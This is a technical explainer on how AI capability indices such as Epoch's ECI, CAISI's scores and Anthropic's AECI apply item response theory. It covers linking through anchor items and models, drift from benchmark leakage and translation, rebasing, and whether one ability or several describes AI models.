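Total input is usually much larger than unique input, because an agent rereads its history at each step. An agent that writes 200,000 tokens and reads 300,000 unique tokens, or 10 million counting repeats, uses 469,000 weighted tokens. This is just under the limit of 500,000 for a SWE-bench Verified task; the limit for PortBench is one million. The scale therefore measures ability under a given token limit, and an AI model that makes good use of longer runs could do better than its score indicates. CAISI's SWE-bench scores tend to be lower than those of other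 evaluators, probably in part because of this limit.

The scores look like chess ratings. According to CAISI, a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so one logit is about 174 points. CAISI's earlier rule that 200 points triple the odds describes the same scale, because 200 points multiply the odds by the square root of ten, which is 3.16 before rounding.

In the DeepSeek evaluation, GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. Under the fitted model, this 460-point gap means that GPT-5.5's odds of success on any task are about 14 times as high (10^(460/400) ≈ 14). If DeepSeek V4 Pro has a 10% chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 has a 61% chance. If DeepSeek V4 Pro has a 50% chance, GPT-5.5 has a 93% chance. Each score has a 95% margin of 28 points, so the 95% interval for the odds ratio is about 11 to 18 if the two errors are independent.

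Averaging over tasks of different difficulty shrinks the odds ratio between two models, so published percentages can show a smaller gap than the models have on each task. On PortBench, GPT-5.5 scored 78% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 44%, an odds ratio of 4.5 to 1. On ARC-AGI-2, the successor to ARC-AGI, they scored 79% and 46%, a ratio of 4.4 to 1. Both results are compatible with a ratio of 14 to 1 on every task. Suppose DeepSeek V4 Pro has a 90% chance on half of a benchmark's tasks and 10% on the other half, for an average of 50%. At 14 to 1, GPT-5.5 has chances of 99% and 61%, for an average of 80%, and the ratio for the whole benchmark is 4 to 1.

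The scores on SWE-bench Verified, 81% and 74%, are harder to explain in this way. Their odds ratio is 1.5 to 1, so the explanation would hold only if nearly all the tasks were either very easy or almost impossible for both models. More likely, the two models are closer on this benchmark than their overall scores imply.

With task-level results, an analyst can also estimate missing scores. CAISI had results for DeepSeek V4 Pro on only some of the 285 hacking challenges in its CTF-Archive-Diamond benchmark, so it used the fitted model to estimate a score of 32% on the full set.

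In May 2026 CAISI said that it would soon release a fuller account of its method, but it does not appear to have done so by early December. Its July assessment of GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, covers 35 AI models and 15 benchmarks and adds a separate fit for cybersecurity. The appendix explains the trend lines, but not how CAISI estimates the parameters, whether it uses priors, or how it treats partial credit. PortBench, for instance, is scored as a percentage of tests passed, while the Rasch formula in the appendix is for tasks that a model either solves or fails.

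### Anthropic's internal version

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the new model's abilities and safety, introduced an adapted version of the ECI called the Anthropic ECI (AECI). Anthropic uses the index to check whether its models are improving faster than before, which could be a sign that AI is speeding up AI research.

The AECI uses Epoch's method with different data. The first version covered about 300 AI models, mostly from Epoch's public dataset, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal to Anthropic. Anthropic fits all the data together so that internal and public benchmarks share one difficulty scale. It treats each setting of an AI model, such as with or without step-by-step reasoning, as a separate model, and uses the highest-scoring setting for the trend.

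Anthropic warns that AECI values are not directly comparable with Epoch's, even though both indices put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130. Only a few shared benchmarks and AI models connect Anthropic's internal results to Epoch's, and an error in any of these could shift the Claude models relative to all the others. Anthropic calls the choice of benchmarks the greatest uncertainty in the method, because another reasonable selection could make Claude Mythos Preview look stronger or weaker.

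A model's AECI score can also change from one system card to the next. In July 2026, Anthropic reported 162.1 for Claude Opus 5 and 161.3 for Claude Mythos 5. In September, after more results had come in, Anthropic revised these scores to 160.7 and 159.5, and reported 162.0 for the new Claude Mythos 5.1. Mythos 5.1 therefore leads Opus 5 by 1.3 points in the September fit, but it would appear 0.1 points weaker if compared with Opus 5's July score. These differences are all small compared with the 95% intervals, and the interval for Mythos 5.1 runs from 158.2 to 169.0. The index remained in use, and *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses it in a review of the November system card.

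Anthropic computes the intervals by repeating the fit 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks, and taking the range that contains 95% of the results. This shows how much the score depends on individual benchmarks, which the ECI's Bayesian intervals do not measure directly. The intervals are probably too narrow to show how much the score would vary with an entirely different set of benchmarks, because any two of the random selections share most of their benchmarks. For a simple average, the spread across such 80% samples is half the usual standard error.

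### Whole benchmarks or single tasks

Treating a whole benchmark as one item lets an index cover a much wider range of subjects and difficulties. Ho and colleagues chose this approach because they wanted that range and many benchmarks publish only an average score. They also avoided running most of the tests themselves. A scale built from single tasks needs either its own test runs or benchmarks with published records of models' answers to each task. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had such records, but only for safety benchmarks.

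A benchmark's average score doesn't show how difficulty varies among its tasks. Suppose half the tasks have a difficulty of −4 logits and half have a difficulty of 4. An AI model with an ability of −1 scores 48%, and one with an ability of 1 scores 52%, because both solve nearly all the easy tasks and almost none of the hard ones. The true curve of score against ability is flat in the middle and steep on both sides. A two-parameter curve for the whole benchmark cannot have this shape, so it will misestimate ability somewhere along the scale. Fitting individual tasks would handle the two groups correctly.

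Results for single tasks also make it easier to find faulty items and to compare AI models that attempted different parts of a benchmark. But if every AI model attempted every task, this detail adds little to the Rasch model's ability estimates, which depend only on the number of tasks solved (or the weighted number, if tasks have weights like CAISI's).

Benchmark-level fits also give a benchmark about twice the weight if someone splits it into two similar halves and enters them separately, even though no AI model has answered any new questions. Ho and colleagues acknowledge this flaw, and the current ECI has much the same problem. For example, a benchmark of 200 questions with a noise level of 0.1 counts as 25 independent answers. Most of the noise comes from AI models being unusually good or bad at this kind of question, which affects both halves. Each half therefore counts as about 22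 answers, and the two together as 44. An AI model that is unusually good at such questions would gain from the split.

Splitting a benchmark has no effect on an unweighted fit to single tasks, because the 200 questions stay the same. But such a fit treats the questions as independent evidence, which may make it much too confident, and it lets the longest benchmarks dominate. Weighting benchmarks equally, as CAISI's fit does, keeps long benchmarks from dominating but partly brings back the splitting problem. If a domain has three benchmarks and one is split in two, the two parts together make up half of the domain, up from a third. The effect on the total is limited because the domain still counts for a fifth of it.

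## How can models that took different tests share one scale?

Two AI models that took different tests can be compared only if the tests share some items or if some other AI models took both tests. Psychometricians call the shared items or test takers "anchors", and they call the process of using them to put the results on one scale "linking".

### Common items and common test takers

Suppose an analyst fits the Rasch model to last year's results and, separately, to this year's. Each fit has its own arbitrary zero. If an item in both tests has a difficulty of 0.9 in the old fit and 0.3 in the new one, the new values are 0.6 too low, and adding 0.6 to every new ability and difficulty puts both years on one scale. Under the two-parameter model the units can differ as well, so the conversion needs two constants:

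θ_old = Aθ_new + B, b_old = Ab_new + B, a_old = a_new / A.

A corrects the unit and B corrects the zero point. In principle, one shared item is enough to calculate both constants, because it has a slope and a difficulty. A shared AI model has only an ability, so a conversion based on shared models needs at least two.

*Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) uses common items to build a scale that can be extended with new items. It starts with a panel of reference models and keeps the items on which at least one of them succeeds between 20% and 80% of the time. It estimates the difficulty of these items with a Rasch fit. Nearly all of them may be easy for a model much stronger than the panel, so the method generates harder items that the model has about a 50% chance of getting right.

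*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) links sets of items through common test takers. Fitting a three-parameter model to a whole benchmark at once would have taken too much computation, so the study split the items into subsets, fitted each separately, and aligned the results. Every AI model had answered every item, so all the AI models, between 3,467 and 4,680 per benchmark, served as anchors. Human exams rarely have this advantage, because few candidates can take every exam.

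An AI model with fixed weights is also a steadier anchor than a person, since it does not learn or forget between tests. But its settings have to stay the same too. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* specifies that the version of GPT-5 Epoch AI sets at 150 is the one with medium reasoning effort. And once a developer withdraws a model, nobody can run it on new benchmarks.

*A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, an independent project, matched its scale to Epoch's by fixing the same two models at the same values. Two models are just enough to determine the constants A and B, so the scales will match at those models whether or not they agree elsewhere. Checking for agreement elsewhere requires more shared models.

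### Fitting everything at once, or separately

Epoch AI and CAISI avoid a separate alignment step by fitting their whole response matrix at once. Each item has one difficulty for all AI models, old and new, and each AI model has one ability across all items. The results are therefore linked through the items that several models took and the models that took several items.

The alternative is to fit each period or test separately and then estimate A and B from the anchors. The mean-sigma method uses only their difficulties:

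A = SD(old difficulties) / SD(new difficulties),

B = mean(old difficulties) − A × mean(new difficulties).

This is simple, but it treats every difficulty estimate as equally reliable. For an item that almost no AI model solves, several combinations of slope and difficulty may fit the data about equally well. For example, after alignment, one fit might give an anchor item a slope of 0.5 and a difficulty of 6, while the other gives it a slope of 0.6 and a difficulty of 5. The difficulties differ by one unit, but for abilities between −2 and 2 the predicted chances of success differ by at most 2.3 percentage points.

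Characteristic-curve methods instead compare the predicted chances of a correct answer. The Haebara method chooses the A and B that minimise the squared gaps between each anchor's old and new curves over a range of abilities. The Stocking–Lord method adds up the anchors' curves before comparing the old and new totals, so a gap on one item can cancel an opposite gap on another.

Jewsbury, Nydick and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks*, compared separate fits with a joint one on the Duolingo English Test, a language exam that constantly gains new items. They fitted four quarters separately, each with tens of thousands of items and hundreds of thousands of test takers. They then repeatedly removed the tenth of the anchors that disagreed most with a provisional mean-sigma link, and aligned the quarters with a version of Haebara's method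 that limits the influence of anchors with large gaps. The resulting difficulties correlated 0.998 with those from a single fit to all the data, and the log slopes correlated 0.991.

Jewsbury and colleagues also repeated the alignment for many random draws from each quarter's plausible parameter values, so the final error margins include uncertainty about the link. An analyst who estimates A and B once and treats them as exact will report error margins that are too narrow. This matters more for AI models, where a link may depend on a handful of anchors.

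Duolingo needs separate fits because refitting its entire history takes a lot of compute and may require more memory than is available. AI capability indices don't have this problem, because the least-squares fit by Ho and colleagues takes seconds. Separate fits are still useful for diagnosis because they can reveal that an item has become easier relative to the others, while a joint fit forces each item to have one difficulty.

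### The matrix as a network

A response matrix can be drawn as a network in which each score is a line connecting an AI model to an item. If the network has two unconnected parts, the data can't be used to compare them, because adding 3 to every ability and difficulty in one part would not change the prediction for any of these scores.

Software may return an answer anyway. If all abilities have a normal prior centred on zero, the average ability in each part ends up near zero. If one part contains models from 2020 and the other contains models from 2026, this amounts to assuming that the two generations are equally able on average.

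Linking old and new benchmarks through only a few models is better than having no link, but it can still be misleading. Suppose a few AI models took both sets of benchmarks, and each is typically 0.5 logits better or worse on the new ones than its results on the old ones would suggest. The link then has a standard error of 0.5/√2, or 0.35 logits, with two shared models and 0.16 with ten. All the new models share this error, so testing more of them does not reduce it. Comparisons within each generation stay accurate, but the distance between generations may be wrong, which would make a trend line through both too steep or too flat. If the benchmarks are replaced four times, and each link has an independent standard error of 0.35 logits, the estimated distance from the first generation to the last has a standard error of 0.7 logits.

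The bridging models also need informative scores on both benchmarks. A model that scores 98% on the old benchmark and 3% on the new one links the two only weakly, because each of its answers carries about a tenth as much information as it would if the model scored 50%. If the new benchmark is far harder than the old one, no model can score in the middle on both, so linking them requires benchmarks of intermediate difficulty.

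CAISI keeps older tests in its fit as "historical benchmarks", even when it no longer reports them in its main results. They include Cybench and CVE-Bench for cybersecurity and MMLU-Pro for general knowledge. Removing them would cut many of the connections between older AI models and recent ones.

A new AI model can also be linked to the other models by a single test. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model, but its hosting arrangements limited them to a few cybersecurity tests. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) placed it on the cyber scale using only ExploitBench, which has 41 tasks about turning known browser flaws into working attacks. Kimi K3 therefore has a wider interval than the other models. Even a wide interval may not account for the possibility that a model is unusually good or bad at this one kind of work. A simulated attack on a corporate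 network, which does not count towards the score, at least supports ranking Kimi K3 above GLM-5.2. On average, Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps and GLM-5.2 completed 11.

The Epoch data are sparsest from 2019 to 2023, with only a handful of AI models. When Ho and colleagues added about 100 early scores, they estimated the step from a GPT-3 model to GPT-4 at 0.6 units and the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 at 1.0. Many users had thought the first step was larger. Ho and colleagues suggest that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the second step feel smaller, but they warn that the early estimates are especially unreliable. When they lowered the minimum number of scores required per AI model, most ability estimates barely changed, but more models had implausibly high or low ones.

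### When an anchor drifts

Linking through items assumes that each anchor is as hard in the second fit as in the first. The following example has three anchors. In the last two columns, the third anchor has leaked into the training data of the newer AI models.

| Anchor | Old difficulty | New difficulty | Shift | New difficulty, item 3 leaked | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | −0.5 | −1.1 | 0.6 | −1.1 | 0.6 |
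| Item 2 | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| Item 3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 | −0.9 | 1.8 |
| Average | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.6 | −0.8 | 1.0 |

Without the leak, each of the three items gives a shift of 0.6, which the analyst should add to the new values. With the leak, the average shift is 1.0, so every new AI model appears 0.4 logits more able than it is, including models that never saw the leaked item. That error is about 69 points on CAISI's scale, more than twice the 95% margin of 28 points that CAISI gives for GPT-5.5.

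Mean-sigma linking does even worse here. The leak shrinks the spread of the new difficulties, and the method rescales as if the unit had changed. It gives A = 1.94 and B = 1.75, so an AI model with an ability of 1 on the new scale moves to 3.7 on the old scale instead of 1.6.

The median shift is still 0.6, which is why robust methods give outlying anchors less influence. These methods work only if most anchors are sound. If two of the three items leak, the median is wrong too. If all three leak and become 1.2 logits easier, every shift is 1.8, and nobody could distinguish the leak from real progress using the anchors alone. A joint fit has the same weakness because it also counts success on leaked items as ability.

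Leaks are only one cause of drift. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) cites earlier studies in which scores depended on the wording of questions, the prompt, how the model's output was sampled, and details of the test software.

A benchmark can also change while keeping its name. According to Stanford AIMS Lab, older AI models were tested on 713 or 880 problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems that grows over time, and newer ones on 1,055. An index that treats the whole benchmark as one item therefore combines scores from three different items. CAISI uses 489 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified.

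Prompts can matter a lot near the top of a benchmark. CAISI ran its mathematics tests on GLM-5.2 with a prompt from the model's developer, and found that scores were 5–10% lower without it. GLM-5.2 scored 97.8% on one of these tests, and a drop of five percentage points from that score is 1.2 logits. The effect on the overall ability estimate would be much smaller because many other items count towards it. BigCodeBench also has two prompt formats for the same programming problems, and Stanford AIMS Lab notes that a model's scores differ between them.

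Better scaffolds and larger token budgets make the same agent task easier each year, so an index that collects scores from many sources will partly measure these improvements. CAISI prevents this by fixing the scaffold and budget, but even official results can differ. For GLM-5.2, CAISI reported an ExploitBench score of 21.4% on July 8, and UK AISI / CAISI reported 24% on July 23. The difference is about two standard errors if both results are equally precise, so it could be due to chance or a small change in the setup.

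### Items that favour one group

An item shows differential item functioning (DIF) if it is harder for one group of test takers than for equally able test takers in another group. The leaked item above shows DIF between older and newer AI models. Test designers usually look for DIF between groups of people, such as candidates who take an exam in different languages.

*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) tested whether item parameters stay the same when questions are translated. The researchers gave 102 AI models the 250 mathematics problems of MGSM in 11 languages, and 103 models a 400-question version of MMLU in seven languages. They fitted one-, two- and three-parameter IRT models separately for each language and, in MMLU, for each subject area.

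Item difficulty carried over moderately well between languages. Under the Rasch model, the rank correlation between the item difficulties in two languages averaged 0.50 on MGSM and 0.52 on MMLU. It was 0.72 for German and Russian on MGSM, but only 0.19 for French and Telugu. Guessing parameters correlated about 0.35 on average, and discriminations only about 0.10. Estimation noise does not seem to explain the low correlation for discriminations, because estimates from two separate halves of the AI models agreed well within each language. This is a problem for linking under the two-parameter model, which uses discriminations to set the unit of the scale.

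Dhar and colleagues looked for DIF by aligning each language with English, using as anchors the quarter of the items whose difficulty ranks varied least across languages. They then measured how far the difficulty of each remaining item had shifted. On MGSM, 48.3% of the tested items had shifted significantly, and the average shift was 1.14 logits. On MMLU, the figures were 31.8% and 1.50 logits. Swahili had the highest share of significantly shifted items on both benchmarks, at 63% on MGSM (tied with Telugu) and 69% on MMLU.

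These shares leave out the anchors, which were the most stable items by design. If none of the anchors shifted, about 36% and 24% of all items did, which is still a lot of drift for questions that are supposed to be the same. However, the AI models all had fewer than 20 billion parameters, and larger models may handle translated questions more consistently.

The result matters for studies such as *The Masked Advantage* (2026), which compares how well AI models do in different languages and assumes that a translated question is equally hard in all of them. Any general effect of language then counts as a difference in ability. Shifts in the difficulty of individual questions may average out over many questions, but they will bias the comparison if they mostly go in one direction.

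Translation is a bigger change than a new prompt or scaffold, so items on an English-language index may be more stable than translated ones. The same method would work for a trend, comparing older and newer AI models instead of two languages, if both groups were large enough and some anchors could be trusted.

### Epoch's tests with other anchors and benchmarks

Ho and colleagues' ability estimates barely changed when they replaced WinoGrande as the anchor, but this is weak evidence against drift. The joint fit includes all the benchmarks whichever one is the anchor, so a new anchor only changes the scale's zero point and unit, apart from small effects of the penalty on large parameter values. A leaked benchmark would distort the estimates just as much with any anchor.

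Ho and colleagues ran a harder test by leaving benchmarks out. They refitted the scale to 100 random selections of their benchmarks and each time estimated how fast the ability of the best AI models was rising. The median estimate was 0.54 units a year, with a 95% interval from 0.43 to 0.64, compared with 0.55 for the full set. So the trend does not depend on any one benchmark. But if most of the benchmarks had drifted in the same direction, nearly every random selection would contain the same error.

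Developers do not choose benchmarks at random. CAISI found that, on the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report, DeepSeek V4 Pro looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier. On the suite CAISI had fixed in advance, it looked more like GPT-5, which was eight months old.

Ho and colleagues therefore also compared two kinds of benchmark. They counted a benchmark as "optimized-for" if at least one of eight leading developers had published a score on it. They estimated model abilities separately from nine such benchmarks and ten others, all from 2024 or later. One benchmark appeared in both groups to link them, and they repeated the comparison with every benchmark as the link. Abilities were 0.12 units higher on the optimized-for benchmarks, about a fifth of a year's progress at the rate of 0.55 units per year. Random splits of the benchmarks often produced gaps of similar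 size, with p-values from 0.10 to 0.37. With so few benchmarks, though, the test could easily miss a real difference equal to a few months of progress.

### What rebasing does to published values

Rebasing means choosing new reference points for a scale. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says Epoch may revisit the ECI's calibration points, although its rough plan at launch was to keep the 130 and 150 scaling as it added benchmarks.

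Suppose Epoch AI moved GPT-5 to 130 and put a newer model, now at 160, at 150. Each published value would change according to

new value = 130 + 2 × (old value − 150).

Claude 3.5 Sonnet would fall from 130 to 90, and a trend of 15 points a year would become 30, but the AI models' capabilities would not have changed. Their order would stay the same, and so would the ratio between any two gaps. A forecast date would also stay the same if the forecaster converted the target too. Going from 160 to 175 at 15 points a year takes one year on the old scale, and the equivalent move from 150 to 180 at 30 points a year takes one year on the new scale. A forecaster who left the target at 175 would get ten months.

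For this reason, Epoch AI describes absolute ECI values and slopes as meaningless on their own, though a change in slope does indicate faster or slower progress. Rules of thumb also need converting when the scale is rebased. The evaluation group METR measures an AI model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. When the ECI launched, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of this time horizon. After the rebasing above, the same doubling would correspond to a gain of 10 points.

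Refitting the index with new results can change the order of the AI models and the relative size of the gaps between them. No formula converts the old values into the new ones exactly. A forecaster who saves each fit can see how much the past values have changed.

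## Is a single ability enough to describe AI models?

An analyst can link two tests even if they measure different things. If one tests coding and the other mathematics, the fit still gives every AI model a single ability estimate. That number blends the two skills in proportions that depend on the items.

### What the assumption says

Unidimensionality means that one number, the ability θ, captures everything about an AI model that affects its chance of success on any item. Items can differ in difficulty, slope or even the shape of their curves, but two AI models of equal ability must have the same chance of success on any given item. If higher ability never lowers the chance of success, the more able of two AI models must also do at least as well as the other on every item. The assumption concerns how AI models differ from one another, not how they work internally. A test of law and chemistry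 can therefore be unidimensional if the AI models that are better at law are always better at chemistry too.

Measurement theorists use the term single cancellation for the rule that two AI models must not swap rank from one item to another. The full definition also requires items to keep their order from one AI model to the next, which two-parameter curves violate when they cross. An analyst can test whether AI models swap rank by running them repeatedly on the same items. Suppose model A solves a mathematics item in 70 of 100 attempts and model B in 50, while A solves a coding item in 40 and B in 60. Each gap is about 2.9 standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Among 500 items, however, two equally able AI models would show about two gaps this large by chance, so an analyst who finds a reversal by searching many items should run those items again.

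The earlier check on spacing, called double cancellation, compares three AI models across three items. Results can fail this check even if a single ability produced them. The table gives the success rates that the two-parameter model predicts for three AI models.

| AI model | Item 1 (slope 1, difficulty 0.5) | Item 2 (slope 0.5, difficulty −2) | Item 3 (slope 2, difficulty −0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
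| A (ability 0) | 38% | 73% | 73% |
| B (ability 1) | 62% | 82% | 95% |
| C (ability 2) | 82% | 88% | 99% |

C beats B and B beats A on every item, so the ranking of the AI models is the same on each. A does better on item 2 than B does on item 1 (73% against 62%), and B does better on item 3 than C does on item 2 (95% against 88%). Double cancellation then requires A to do at least as well on item 3 as C does on item 1, but it fails because A scores 73% and C scores 82%. This failure doesn't change the ranking, but there would be no single ranking if the models swapped rank between items.

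A rank swap can come from a faulty item, such as one with a wrong answer key, or from a second ability. Removing faulty items fixes the first problem. A second ability produces a consistent pattern across subjects that no choice of curve can remove. Stanford AIMS Lab recommends either limiting the claim to one subject or fitting more than one ability.

### The evidence for one ability

Researchers have mostly studied correlations between benchmark scores, which are easier to get than repeated samples. Epoch AI compared how benchmarks in its database rank AI models, using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The median correlation was 0.73 across all pairs of benchmarks, 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. A coding benchmark therefore predicts the ranking on a mathematics benchmark almost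 as well as another mathematics benchmark does.

Ho and colleagues checked how closely their fitted abilities, difficulties and slopes reproduce actual scores. The average R² (the share of the variation in scores that the fit accounts for) was 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 on those with more than 40. The fit used these same scores, so the figures measure how well a single ability per model summarises known results. Predictions for new results would probably be somewhat worse.

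Researchers use factor analysis to look for a few hidden variables that could explain the correlations among many scores. They often decide how many to keep by comparing the data with a same-sized table of random numbers. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, applied this test to 96 configurations of AI models on 12 benchmarks. The largest component accounted for 79.4% of the variation, and the second was smaller than random data would produce. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) also found a single factor, which accounted for 75% of the variation, for 156 language models on 10 benchmarks. Both studies used scores from the website Artificial Analysis, so the second result is only partly independent of the first.

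Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, summarise such results as an effective number of dimensions,

ED = 1 / Σλ²,

where λ is the share of the variation that each component accounts for. One component with everything gives 1, and six equal components give 6. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, which tested thousands of open-weight models on six benchmarks, the value was 1.7. For the 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro it was only 1.1, although they range from physics to the humanities.

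A single ability may describe AI models better than it describes people, because language models all begin by learning to predict internet text. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) hypothesizes that this shared objective dominates performance on most benchmarks, whatever training comes later.

### Where one number falls short

The errors in Epoch's predictions follow a pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted from its overall ability and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images as well as text, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. The natural explanation is that Anthropic put more effort into coding and Google DeepMind into images, though Ho and colleagues regard two benchmarks as weak evidence for this.

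Greg Burnham's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, published by Epoch AI, looked for the same pattern across the whole database. He took benchmarks from 2023 onwards and AI models with at least eight scores, and applied principal components analysis, which finds the weighted sums of scores that capture the most variation. The first component had positive weights on all the main benchmarks and captured about half of the variation. The second was barely larger than chance would produce. Its weights were positive for tasks in which an AI model works as an agent, such as operating a computer or doing office work, and negative for video, visual physics and the hardest mathematics problems. The five AI models with the highest values on this component were all Claude models, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI.

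A colleague of Burnham's could recognise the component at a glance, which makes it more credible than its size alone would. But the method may exaggerate it, because Burnham filled gaps in the table with scores from the most similar AI models, and for a Claude model these are often other Claude models. Later data support the coding half of the pattern. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that recent Claude models still beat their general ECI on software engineering, while Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 scored within one point of their general ECI in mathematics. An AI model built for a single subject would be a more extreme case, and Epoch AI warns that it may get a low ECI however good it is at that subject.

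A second ability should also improve predictions. Zhu left out one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven, using either their average or three separate factors. For four benchmarks of professional and agentic work, the average explained 77.1% of the variation in the left-out scores and the three factors explained 80.8%. The improvement was statistically clear with linear methods, but methods based on decision trees, which were less accurate overall, predicted better from the average. So the data contain more than one dimension, but the extra dimensions explain only a few more percentage points of the variation.

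Some of the evidence against a single ability is weaker than it looks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* removes the first component from the scores of 19 AI models on five benchmarks and finds that 7 of the 10 remaining correlations are negative, with an average of −0.24. But subtracting what five benchmarks have in common forces the average correlation to about −1/4, because the remainders must roughly cancel out. The pattern among the pairs is more informative. The two benchmarks with hard mathematics and science questions stay positively correlated (0.59), and so do the ones with school arithmetic and short programs (0.53). *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) found a similar split after fitting one factor to the Open LLM Leaderboard. AI models that did unusually well at following precise instructions tended to do worse than expected on science questions and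 multi-step reasoning.

Correlations cannot explain why a common factor exists, but Burnham describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so developers can only improve performance on all of them together. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them, so developers pay for progress on each. Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds. Burnham takes the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the contingent world, since a strong focus on coding agents did not make Claude models exceptional at mathematics. The distinction matters to forecasters because in a contingent world, a skill that developers neglect can lag while the index keeps rising.

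### Why a wide range of AI models hides differences in profile

The strength of the common factor depends on which AI models are in the sample. Suppose that an AI model's coding ability is g + s and its mathematics ability is g − s, where g is its general level and s its specialisation. If g and s are unrelated, the correlation between the two abilities is

(Var(g) − Var(s)) / (Var(g) + Var(s)).

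In a sample that runs from tiny to huge AI models, general ability g might have a standard deviation of 2 logits and specialisation s one of 0.5. The correlation is then 0.88, and a single factor seems to explain nearly all the variation. Among frontier models alone, the standard deviation of g might be only 0.3. If that of s is still 0.5, the correlation is −0.47, and the models differ most in their profiles.

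Sha and Zhao found this kind of reversal in real data. Scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, and MuSR, a test of reasoning about long stories, had a correlation of about 0.5 across 4,576 open-weight models, but −0.64 across 188 mostly well-known ones. They attribute most of the reversal to the groups' different mixes of model sizes. The correlation in the smaller group stayed negative after they adjusted for size, so selection or training style probably matters too.

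Sha and Zhao also prove that if two benchmarks have a correlation of ρ, no index that gives both a positive weight can have a correlation above √((1 + ρ)/2) with both. At Epoch AI's median of 0.73, the limit is 0.93. At −0.64 it is 0.42, so any such index would describe at least one of the two benchmarks poorly. The top model then depends on the choice of weights. When Sha and Zhao drew 10,000 random sets of weights for the leaderboard's six benchmarks, the top model changed in 38% of the draws. The leader under equal weights ranked 441st on MATH.

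Model size and release date account for a good part of the common factor. Kearns (2026) concluded in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the dominant factor in the leaderboard's results is largely a stand-in for model size. Many frontier developers do not publish model sizes, so Zhu adjusted for release date instead. In a three-factor fit, this lowered the first factor's share of the common variation from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the estimate is uncertain enough that the true drop could be zero. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, a similar adjustment lowered the first component's share from 90% to 77%.

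A strong common factor therefore remains after the general rise over time is removed. But adjusting for release date does not remove every difference in scale. Developers often release a large and a small version of an AI model together, and Zhu's sample lists the same AI model at different reasoning settings as separate rows. The remaining factor may still mostly reflect the gap between large and small models, or between long and short reasoning.

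The common factor may have weakened at the frontier. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reports that it explained 92% of the variation among AI models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 64% among those released since September 2024, when reasoning models arrived. The second figure is based on four AI models, which is far too few to be reliable. Sha and Zhao had enough data for a better comparison, at least for open-weight models. They sorted the leaderboard by average score and computed the effective number of dimensions for 500 models at a time. It was 2.65 among the weakest, fell to 1.40 in the upper middle, and rose to 2.52 among the strongest. So a single ability can summarize several years of progress well even if it is a poor guide to which of today's best AI models is ahead.

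### Models with several abilities

Multidimensional item response theory gives each AI model several abilities and gives each item a weight for each of them. With two abilities, the formula is

P = σ(a(k₁θ₁ + k₂θ₂ − d)),

where k₁ and k₂ are the weights and d sets the difficulty. Let θ₁ be coding and θ₂ mathematics, and let a and d both be 1. An AI model with abilities of 2 and 0 has a 73% chance on a pure coding item and 27% on a pure mathematics item. For an AI model with abilities of 0 and 2, the chances are the other way round. On an item that weights both skills at 0.5, each has a 50% chance. The formula therefore allows the rank swaps that a single ability rules out.

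Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, tested how much the extra abilities help. They collected the answers of 65 AI models to 109,564 items from 163 tasks and fitted a model with one general ability that counts on every item and two further abilities. In each of 20 rounds, they estimated the item parameters from 55 AI models and treated the other 10 as new. For each new AI model, a program chose items one at a time, selecting those expected to be most informative, and then predicted the AI model's average score on tasks it had not attempted.

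After 16 answers, the multidimensional model's predictions for 112 unseen tasks were off by less than 7 percentage points on average, but the ordinary two-parameter model, with one ability, did about as well. With 128 answers, the multidimensional model's average error fell below 6 points, and it beat the one-ability model on every task. A rough estimate of an AI model's general level is therefore enough for fairly accurate predictions, but measuring its particular strengths and weaknesses takes more data. The main experiments left out reasoning models and used mostly short tasks with clear answers, so long agentic work could need more dimensions.

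Human scores give much clearer evidence for several abilities than AI scores do. Most people solve nearly all the puzzles in ARC-AGI and do little better than guessing on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, while many AI models show the opposite pattern. No single ability can produce both patterns. The independent project that matched its scale to Epoch's therefore built a version of the ECI with four abilities, and included groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts, as extra test takers. The four abilities corresponded to abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, agentic work and older question-answering tests. This version predicted scores left out of the fit much better than a version with a single ability did.

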